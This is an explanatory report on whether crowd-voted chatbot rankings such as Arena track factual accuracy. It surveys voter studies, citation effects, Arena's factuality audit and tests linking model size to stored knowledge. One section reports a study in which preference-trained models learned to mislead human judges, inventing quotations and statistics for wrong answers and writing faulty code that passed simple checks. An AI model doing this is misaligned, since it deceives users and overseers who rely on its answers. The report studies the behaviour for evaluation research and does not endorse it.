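A rough calculation shows how much this could affect a ranking. Suppose two models differ only in how often they make factual mistakes, with model A making them in 10% of its answers and model B in 20%. A is right and B wrong in 18% of battles (0.9 × 0.2), and B is right and A wrong in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). In the other 74%, both are right or both are wrong, and the votes split evenly. If voters always chose the correct answer when only one model was right, A would win 55% of all battles, a lead of 35 Arena points. If they chose the correct answer in only 55% of those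 cases, A would win 50.5% of all battles, and its lead would shrink to about 3.5 points. That lead is smaller than the 8-point margin of error of an average model in Chiang and colleagues' data, even though A makes half as many mistakes as B.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for Arena. Arena's voters see two answers side by side, so a contradiction can alert them that at least one is wrong. They also write their own prompts, whereas the experiment's participants didn't choose the topics.

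### Answers that are wrong but persuasive

Companies commonly train chat models on human preferences. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chat model so its answers score higher. If people prefer convincing answers to correct ones, this training could make errors harder to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the story, three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and a bonus for getting it right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 15 minutes' reading, so nobody could read one in full. In a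 second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it.

The judges saw answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times and gives the share of those answers that the judges accepted as correct.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
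|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted preferences, learned from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made them better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing quotations and statistics that readers found more convincing. Their faulty programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own simple tests.

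A later re-examination undermined this apparently direct evidence that training on Arena's votes teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after 482 tokens. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, and could only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

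Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human judging or the other two training setups, but they found a milder form of the truncation problem in the programming task.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but it is still useful evidence about readers, however the arguments were produced. People with money at stake accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the arguments for them were well made, and 47% when they were less well made. An Arena voter facing an equally persuasive answer may have no source text to check it against.

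### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let readers check an answer, and Miroyan and colleagues examined whether voters use them this way. They ran Search Arena, a section of Arena for models with web search, for seven weeks in the spring of 2025 and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They then added answer features to the Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning.

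Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers took about 800 conversations and used a language model to match each claim with its cited page and classify the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the study's standardised scale, a one-unit advantage in either would raise the win rate from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

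So voters seem to have rewarded an irrelevant citation almost as much as a sound one. But a claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true, and many of the cited pages were on a related topic. The study is also correlational. Models that cite more may differ in other ways that voters like, and the authors call for controlled experiments. Still, if many voters had opened the links, the gap between the two coefficients would probably be clearer.

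Answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media also did slightly better than others, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for one about the news, so the voters' preference may be sensible.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a partly different pattern for answers to research questions. Human judges favoured a greater variety of citations, which raised the win rate by 11.7 percentage points, but a higher total number of citations lowered it by 6.5 points. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. Readers can spot such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to discover that it doesn't support a claim. Both results are consistent with readers penalising the faults they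 can see.

### What voters can judge

Several commenters defended Arena's voters in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a January 2026 Hacker News thread about a Surge AI post. One pointed out that Arena asks people which answer best fits their needs, and that someone might want entertainment rather than facts. That may explain votes in about a quarter of Arena's text battles, but accuracy could matter in the rest. In 76% of text battles, Arena found that at least one answer made a claim that could be checked on the web.

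Another commenter said they asked only about niche subjects they knew perfectly well, where they could easily spot mistakes, and assumed that others did the same. Some voters clearly do. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied were about programming and software, where users can often check an answer by running the code. People asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", and presumably most of them knew. Miroyan and colleagues add that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it, so an outside expert can misjudge an answer that served the user well. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and votes don't record whether the user knew it.

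The best evidence in the voters' favor comes from a different experiment in the Search Arena study. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in ordinary text battles, and hid the citations so they couldn't sway voters. Over 544 battles, voters had no clear preference: 143 votes went to the version with search, 156 to the version without, and the rest were ties. When the prompt asked for a fact, however, voters preferred the version with search, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times. Voters therefore respond to something that goes with better information, which may be accuracy itself or the exact dates, names and figures that a search brings in. Such details look authoritative whether or not anyone checks them.

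### Random and shared error

The defenders' most general argument, made by Ni and colleagues, is that individual misjudgements average out. A commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that expertise shouldn't matter as long as users are right more than half the time. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, but the theorem also requires voters' mistakes to be independent of one another.

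Return to model A, which makes half as many mistakes as model B and would win 55% of battles if voters caught every one. Now suppose that B writes more confidently, and that this moves the win rate 8 percentage points in its favour, leaving A with 47%. A single vote is a very noisy measure of the win rate, with a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. If the shared bias is b points, the typical error after n votes is

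√(b² + 50²/n)

The second term shrinks as votes accumulate, but the first does not contain n. With b = 8, the typical error is 9.4 points after 100 votes and 8.0 after 10,000, and it never falls below 8. The chance that A comes out ahead changes as follows, ignoring ties:

| Votes between A and B | Random error only | Random error and shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3% |
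| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

If voters notice few factual mistakes, the more accurate model may have an advantage of only half a percentage point, and a shared bias of one point toward the other model is enough to reverse their order. Extra votes then only make the wrong order more certain.

Some of Arena's noise probably averages out. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those battles, which the researchers attribute to arbitrary choices. Random votes would only make the ranking less precise, but if voters were choosing the friendlier greeting, they would favour the same models each time.

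Mistaken beliefs are less likely to cancel out. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people reward answers that feel right given what they already believe, and that public misconceptions are systematic. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a chatbot gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time and its right answers 67.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong, and they warn against generalising from the result. Such questions may be rare, but on them the average voter is less than 50% likely to be right, which is below what the jury argument requires, so adding voters makes the crowd more likely to choose the wrong answer.

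A bias that voters share, such as a taste for confidence, changes the ranking only if the models differ in the quality that voters favour. Models differ greatly in how readily they answer when they don't know, as their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience illustrate. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study penalised refusals of reasonable requests far more than factual errors. Refusing is not quite the same as admitting ignorance, but if Arena's voters react similarly to both, a model that guesses will often beat one that says it doesn't know.

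## Whether higher-ranked models make fewer false claims

Voters' taste for confident answers would harm the ranking less if the models they prefer also made fewer false claims. Arena reports that higher-ranked models do tend to be more truthful, but only slightly. On July 14, 2026, it launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, using an audit of more than 2 million claims from real conversations on its site. It found a weak positive correlation between a model's score with voters and its score for factuality.

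AI systems checked the 2 million claims, since people could hardly have checked that many. How much the result means depends on how well those systems work and on exactly what Arena counted.

### From claims to a factuality result

Arena draws battles at random from its text and search leaderboards. Software splits each answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, it keeps a claim about the US president's age, but not an opinion on the president's performance or a detail about a character in a story.

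AI agents with web search then check each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers, so that about 80 of every 100 claims rated at 80% should turn out to be true. It then averages the probabilities for each answer, and the answer with the higher average wins. If answer A averages a and answer B averages b, the result for A is

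1 / (1 + e^((b − a)/τ))

Each factuality result runs from 0 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win, and τ sets how large a gap in accuracy must be to produce a decisive result. Arena chooses τ so that factuality results vary as much as human votes do. About 72% of the votes in Jung and colleagues' data named a winner, so most factuality results must also lie close to 0 or 1. A modest difference in accuracy can therefore count as a clear win.

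Suppose a visitor asks about the history of a bridge. Answer A makes eight checkable claims. The agents give seven of them a 95% chance of being true. They give the eighth, a wrong opening date, a 15% chance, so A averages 85%. Answer B makes three claims at 95% each. If τ is 0.05, A's result is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, and B's is 0.88. B wins even though A contains seven claims that are probably true and B contains only three.

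Arena has separate rules for answers that make no checkable claims:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | Depends on the gap between their averages, as above |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None, so only the vote counts |

### Adding the results to the votes

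Arena fits a single set of scores to the votes and the factuality results together. It looks for the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factuality results) + a small penalty

where w is the factuality weight, 25% by default. Each misfit is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model, the same quantity that ordinary maximum likelihood minimises. The penalty discourages extreme scores. With w at zero the formula gives the usual ranking by votes, and with w at 100% it ranks models by factuality alone.

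With only two models and no penalty, the fitted win rate is 75% of the win rate in votes plus 25% of the average factuality result. If model A wins 60% of the votes but averages 0.35 on factuality, its fitted win rate is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 54%. Its lead shrinks from 70 Arena points to 26. A would fall behind only if it averaged below 0.2 on factuality.

A leading model that is six points ahead of its rival on votes wins 50.9% of them, but it loses first place if its factuality result against that rival averages below about 0.47. A model that lost every factuality comparison could still draw level by winning two-thirds of the votes, a lead of 120 points. Such leads don't occur between neighbours at the top of the table, which is why Arena can claim that a model that isn't factual will be essentially unable to come first.

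The default ranking still uses votes alone. Visitors can select the combined ranking, but they can't change its 25% weight on factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) justifies that weight as heavy enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer. This is a judgment about what a ranking should reward, and other weights would be just as defensible.

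### Which models rise and fall

The audit covered about 130,000 text battles containing over 1.3 million claims, and about 40,000 search battles containing over 700,000 claims. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. The agents' estimates imply that 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims were true.

Those percentages are similar, but search answers averaged nearly ten claims and text answers five. Search models therefore made more false claims per answer, about one compared with 0.65 for text models, despite their slightly better percentage. Arena also automatically sends prompts that probably need the web to the search leaderboard, which improves the text figure. By subject, models were most reliable on mathematics and least reliable on legal and government questions.

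The makers of the models differ more clearly:

| Maker | Score as the factuality weight grows | Factuality of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rises or stays flat | Steadily better |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Rises or stays flat | Solid in Grok 4, much worse in 4.1, better since |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Falls or stays flat | Roughly level over the past year |
| Google (Gemini) | Falls or stays flat | Roughly level, with the older 2.5 series still the most factual |
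| Meta | muse-spark-1.1 drops heavily | Much better in 1.1 than in the first muse-spark, but still behind |
| Baidu | ernie-5.1 drops heavily | Not reported |

Most open-source models also lose ground as the weight grows, with Mistral's medium-3.5 and a Tencent model as exceptions.

Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every provider, but only OpenAI's factuality has improved steadily alongside them. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic did not release an Opus model that beat it on factuality until version 4.8. Arena says Gemini seems to be getting less factual. These newer models did not gain votes by making a smaller share of false claims.

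Most of the models that voters rank highest score lower as factuality is given more weight. This would happen even if voters simply ignored accuracy, so it doesn't show that they favour inaccurate models. When two measures are weakly correlated, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other. With a correlation of 0.2, a model two standard deviations above average on votes should be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on factuality, so giving factuality more weight lowers its combined score. OpenAI's models are informative because they mostly avoid this drop.

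Arena calls the correlation "weak" but gives no coefficient in its text, so the value could fall anywhere in a range. If both scores follow a bell curve, the higher-ranked of two randomly chosen models is the more factual one 53% of the time at a correlation of 0.1, and 60% of the time at 0.3. In either case, rank is a poor guide to which of two models is more factual. The correlation would probably be even weaker among the top few models, whose scores are closer together.

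The order of the providers in Arena's audit also differs from what hallucination tests might suggest. OpenAI did better than Google in the audit, but GPT-6.2 Astra had a far higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than Google's Gemini 4 models. The results don't directly contradict each other, because those models are newer than the audit and the two tests measure different things. Everyday prompts may seldom require knowledge that a model lacks, so a model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer could still make few false claims in ordinary conversation.

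### The limits of an average

Arena's factuality score measures claim accuracy, which researchers usually call precision. It leaves out recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. Of the two hypothetical models described earlier, the cautious Q would score higher than P in the audit, even though P had more factual knowledge and gave its users far more true information.

Padding an answer with easy claims can also raise a score that averages over claims. An answer with four claims, one of them false, is 75% accurate. If the model adds six obvious truths, the answer becomes 90% accurate, though the false claim is still there. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong publication date.

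Under Arena's rules, an answer without checkable claims can tie or win on factuality but never lose. Suppose a model declines every request, and its rivals' answers are false overall in 10% of the battles that count. The model wins those battles and ties the rest, for an average score of 0.55, which puts it 35 points ahead of its rivals on factuality alone. Arena acknowledges that an answer with no claims is perfectly factual and completely useless, and relies on people to vote against it. That should work against outright refusals, but it will work less well against answers that are slightly too short and vague, because these may lose few votes.

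Other researchers try to avoid the problem by reporting more than one number. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports precision along with the number of supported claims and a helpfulness rating, so that a model can't score well with correct but irrelevant statements. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures precision and recall separately. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision of the models tested but the highest recall and the best combined score. On another set, it had the highest precision but limited recall.

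### How reliable the checkers are

Checking each claim against the web is probably better than asking an AI system for an overall verdict. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, planted increasing numbers of errors in the answers, and tested whether automated scores fell as the errors increased. Language models acting as judges tracked the errors less reliably than more explicit methods. A promising alternative used one model to split an answer into sentences and a second, specialised model to test whether the evidence supported each sentence. Arena's procedure is closer to this alternative than to asking for an overall verdict.

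But splitting answers into claims creates its own difficulties. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how FActScore, an influential early method, worked only for biographies. Critics of a later method objected that its relevance filter discarded many checkable claims. Arena's filter also decides which claims count, so a model whose errors tend to be vague or hard to look up will seem more accurate than it is.

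Checkers may also be least accurate on the claims that matter most, those that directly answer the user's question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 claims from AI answers about misleading stories on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on these direct answers than on supplementary claims, a difference that an overall accuracy figure didn't show. They also did worse when they had to find the evidence in longer documents or in several sources. Rumours are harder to check than most of what people ask on Arena, and Arena's agents may be better than these six models. But if they share this weakness, the audit is least reliable on the claims that directly answer users' questions.

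Some claims are true on one date and false on another, so Niwa and colleagues judged each claim as of a fixed time. For example, Arena's help page lists a height of 330 metres for the Eiffel Tower as an incorrect claim, but it has been correct since 2022, when a new antenna raised the tower from 324 metres. An agent that relied on an old web page would make the same mistake, though the help page's error isn't evidence about the agents.

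Arena defines a true claim as one that credible online sources support, but those sources can be wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 chatbot conversations. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Some errors were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had repeated. A search agent would probably mark these as true. Other errors were slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes, but another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

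Finding errors in nine out of 12 responses is compatible with Arena's figure of 87% of claims being true. If each claim has an independent 87% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has a 50% chance of containing at least one error. With only 12 responses, the 95% interval around the hand-checked figure is also wide, from 43% to 95%.

Errors that affect every model equally would add noise to the ranking and make the link with votes look weaker than it is. Errors that favour some models would be worse. In a separate analysis, Arena found that language models acting as judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. Arena does not name the models behind its search agents, so outsiders can't tell whether any provider's models benefit in the same way. Looking up a claim leaves less room for this bias than choosing the better of two answers, but an agent could still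 accept a mistake that its own model would have made. Calibration doesn't rule this out, because estimates can be right on average but too generous to one provider and too harsh on another.

### Whether voters pick the more accurate answer

A correlation across models can't show whether accuracy wins votes in a particular battle. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) examines this using 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models, from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, where 10 means every checkable claim is right and any code would run. One answer about China's college entrance exam got a 5 because it gave the right dates for two years but wrongly claimed the exam usually falls on the last weekend of June.

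When the two scores differed, the answer with the higher score won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. That rose to 64% when the scores fell in different bands (0 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10). More accurate answers may also be better in other ways, so Fradkin and colleagues fitted a model of voters' choices that included length, formatting, tone and which language model wrote the answer. It gives these win rates for a voter with average tastes. The third row is calculated from their estimates.

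| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 3 | 79% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

Voters react strongly to serious errors but not much to small ones. A minor mistake reduces an answer's chance of winning less than being one standard deviation shorter than its rival does. Still, Fradkin and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects voters' choices more than anything else they measured, a more favourable result for voters than most of the experiments on human judgment described earlier.

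How much accuracy affects votes depends on the voter and the prompt. An estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight, although a model in which 10% mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data about equally well. Accuracy also counts for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. On a prompt one standard deviation further in that direction, a perfect answer beats one that scores 7 only 54% of the time.

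Accuracy matters a lot to voters but is only weakly correlated with the ranking, partly because models differ from one another much less than their individual answers do. Differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. Voters can therefore often pick the better of two answers and still give the more accurate model only a small advantage, because the less accurate model so often gives the better answer.

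Of the two models above, one makes mistakes in 10% of its answers and the other in 20%. If each mistake lowers the accuracy score from 10 to 3, voters with average tastes would prefer the more accurate model in 52.9% of battles, a lead of about 20 Arena points. If each mistake lowers the score only to 7, the lead would be about 5 points. A model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its rival's would lead by about 70 points. Writing longer answers can therefore raise a model's rank more than halving its errors, even though voters care about both.

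These estimates depend on a judge that gave each answer an overall verdict, the kind of checking that *Can We Trust the Judges?* found less reliable. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same band as GLM 5.2 did, but only 46% of those GLM 5.2 had put in the middle band. When each judge gave the two answers in a battle different scores, the judges agreed on which was better 84% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is. But plausible falsehoods that fool both the judge and the voters would make accuracy seem more important than it is, because the judge would give them high scores and the voters would reward them.

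### Answers with more of the relevant facts

Voters may also care about how much an answer tells them, which Arena's audit doesn't measure. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,103 battles from Search Arena. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 read the two answers and passages from the web pages they had used, then listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain, about 12 or 13 per battle. It then checked how many of these each answer included, giving partial credit for facts it only partly covered. This measures recall, whereas Arena's factuality score measures precision.

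Users chose a winner in 3,475 of the battles. They chose the answer with the higher nugget score in 1,862 of these (54%) and the other answer in 817. In the remaining 796, the two scores were too close to separate. Leaving those out, users chose the higher-scoring answer 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was somewhat higher on questions that called for a lot of knowledge. Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous prompts. One user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred the answer about cooking them, but the answer about their history and nutritional value had the higher nugget score.

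So voters tend to prefer answers that contain more of the relevant facts, but the nuggets needn't be true. GPT-4.1 drew them partly from the answers, so a false statement could become a nugget and earn credit for the model that made it. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues removed the web pages and used only the two answers, the nugget score's agreement with users' votes hardly changed, so that agreement doesn't depend on checking the answers against a source.

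Longer answers also have room for more facts, and Miroyan and colleagues found that they tended to win in Search Arena. Length was less than half as strongly associated with winning when the user had asked for a specific fact, so it may not fully explain why answers with more nuggets win on questions of knowledge. An answer that makes more claims also has more chances to include a false one. A voter who rewards coverage without checking accuracy can therefore favour a model with more factual knowledge even when its answer contains more errors.

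## Whether rankings follow stored knowledge and model size

Arena's factuality audit checks the claims models make in ordinary conversation, and a model can do well on it without knowing much. Scores on tests of stored knowledge, at least those that ask for rare facts, rise fairly steadily with the number of parameters. If voters rewarded knowledge, larger models should tend to rank higher, and the models that recall the most should be near the top.

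Among nine leading models of mid-2026, scores on the most detailed test of rare facts have almost no relationship to crowd rankings. But nine models is a very small sample, and the test counts admitting ignorance as a failure, which lowers the scores of some of the models voters like best.

### Why larger models recall more rare facts

A model stores facts in its parameters, and each parameter can hold a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relies on two estimates of that limit: about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with made-up facts, and about 3.6 bits, from later work by Morris and colleagues. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying the year a university opened, given only that it was between 1500 and 2025, takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most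 about 220 million such years. The real number is far lower, because the parameters must also store grammar and reasoning skills and link each year to the right university.

Better training can fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but not more facts like a company's founding year, which the model can't work out from anything else it knows. A model that recalls many such facts must have enough parameters to store them, and Li uses this to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret.

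Which facts a model remembers depends largely on how often its training text states them. A few facts appear in millions of documents, but most appear in only a handful, and larger models remember more of these rare facts. Even facts about famous subjects can be rare. Thousands of texts mention a well-known bridge, for example, but few give the year it opened. For places and institutions with entries in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models that Li tested recognised 73% of names but only 47% of founding or opening years.

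Suppose each step toward more obscure facts requires a model ten times larger. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each step, accuracy will then rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. Researchers call this relationship log-linear because the scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size. The line is straight only because the questions range widely in difficulty. If they were all equally obscure, accuracy would be close to zero for small models, climb steeply over a narrow range of sizes, and then level off.

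### The knowledge-probe study

Li assembled 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones, such as who designed the Sydney Opera House. Most of the hard ones either came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or asked for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. One question in the most obscure tier asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).

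The tiers were based on six reference models of increasing ability, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that all six missed went into the seventh tier. Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates. A later audit removed another 89 questions with ambiguous names or faulty answers, which left 1,311 questions.

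A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. Naming a computer scientist's field without a supporting detail earns half a point. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. For 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count, the best-fitting line was

accuracy = 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The formula predicts 47% accuracy for a model with 27 billion parameters and 63% for one with 270 billion. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in their accuracy (R² = 0.91). The gain per tenfold increase in size averaged about 16 points across the tiers, but it was 7 points in the first tier, where small models already did well, 30 in the fourth, and 2 in the seventh, where nearly all models did badly.

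Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of a model's size from its accuracy. To test these estimates, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. A band that should contain the true size 90% of the time extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, an accuracy of 82.6% gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, but anything from 1.5 to 15 trillion is plausible. This band is probably too narrow, because very few open models have more than a trillion parameters.

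Part of the close fit comes from Li's choices. The 93 models exclude some that declined to answer unusually often or whose later training had damaged their recall. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, the R² was 0.815. Li also discarded questions that broke the order of the reference models, which favours a steady rise with size. The link between size and recall would probably survive without these choices, since it also appears in other tests, but an R² of 0.91 likely overstates how tight it is.

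Sturb and LawrenceC sharply criticized the first version of the study in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show that GPT-5.5 has 9.7T parameters?* (2026). They suspected that an AI system had written most of the code with little checking. Li has since said that an AI agent did the coding, experiments and writing under supervision, and credits the two critics with finding a mismatch between the paper and its code. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said they were left unchanged. On the current questions, this choice alone moves the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 1.5 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters. The revised study dropped the penalty, so the problem no longer arises, but the episode shows how unreliable size estimates for closed models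 can be.

The study also compared two ways of counting parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and the number active for each token explained 41%. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. It scored 56.4%, close to the dense Llama 3 70B (57.0%) and far above the dense Llama 3.2 3B (31.8%). A mixture-of-experts model can therefore use about as little computation per token as a small model and still store about as much factual knowledge as a large one.

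### What newer models gain without growing

Li also looked at how well scores on standard tests track model size, using figures the models' makers published. The third column below gives the R² for each test, and the fourth gives the R² for Li's questions on the same models. The last column shows how fast scores rose with release date among models of equal size.

| Test | Models | R² with size | R² for Li's questions | Points gained per month at equal size |
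|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Scores on tests that depend more on reasoning are less closely related to model size, and newer models have improved on these tests faster. A new model can score 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than a model of the same size from a year earlier. SimpleQA, which tests only factual recall, shows almost no such improvement. Its questions were not selected using models of different sizes, so its results independently support the link between size and recall, though they cover only ten models.

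In a larger check, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated the effect of release date after allowing for size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The "densing law", a proposal by Xiao and colleagues that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, would imply a rise of 1.29 points a month. The data rule out a rise that fast but are consistent with a slower one of up to 4 points a year, about what a model would gain by nearly doubling in size.

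Preference scores have changed more like GPQA scores than like SimpleQA scores. Arena's own audit found that preference scores had risen over time for nearly every provider. A model can therefore rank above its predecessor because it reasons better or writes more appealing answers, even if it is no larger and recalls no more rare facts.

### Other tests of rare facts

Asking models for scholarly references is a second way to measure recall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. Software compared details of the models' 8,913 references, such as title, authors and year, with library records. A language model then judged whether each reference suited the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the software,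 so the others tested its reliability. The software agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed a fake reference as real.

The main analysis covered 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. S stands in for how often the topic appeared in training. For climate change, with 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.81 for a model with 405 billion parameters and 0.26 for one with 8 billion. For rural school dropout, with 32 works, it gives 0.35 and 0.04. Making a model ten times larger helps as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more common.

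Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and size alone explained 42%. Averaging each model's results over topics removes much of the noise, and size then explains 79% of the variation between models. Larger models also recalled papers that were more obscure. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. These results are consistent with larger models recalling less widely known facts. Smith and colleagues did not choose their questions by first testing models of different sizes.

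A third test uses facts on which sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models 1,094 questions drawn from little-read web pages. For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. A complete answer had to give every documented version. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of complete answers rose from 1.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 32.3% for the 397-billion-parameter one. The share of answers that gave no correct version or included a wrong one fell from 81% to 8.5%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better than the largest Qwen3.5 model, giving complete answers 32.0% of the time, although it has four times as many parameters (1.6 trillion).

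### Facts that models store but can't recall

A wrong answer on these tests doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the fact by continuing the text or answering a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For instance, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

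Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer). Less popular facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones but were much harder to recall. With thinking, models could recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

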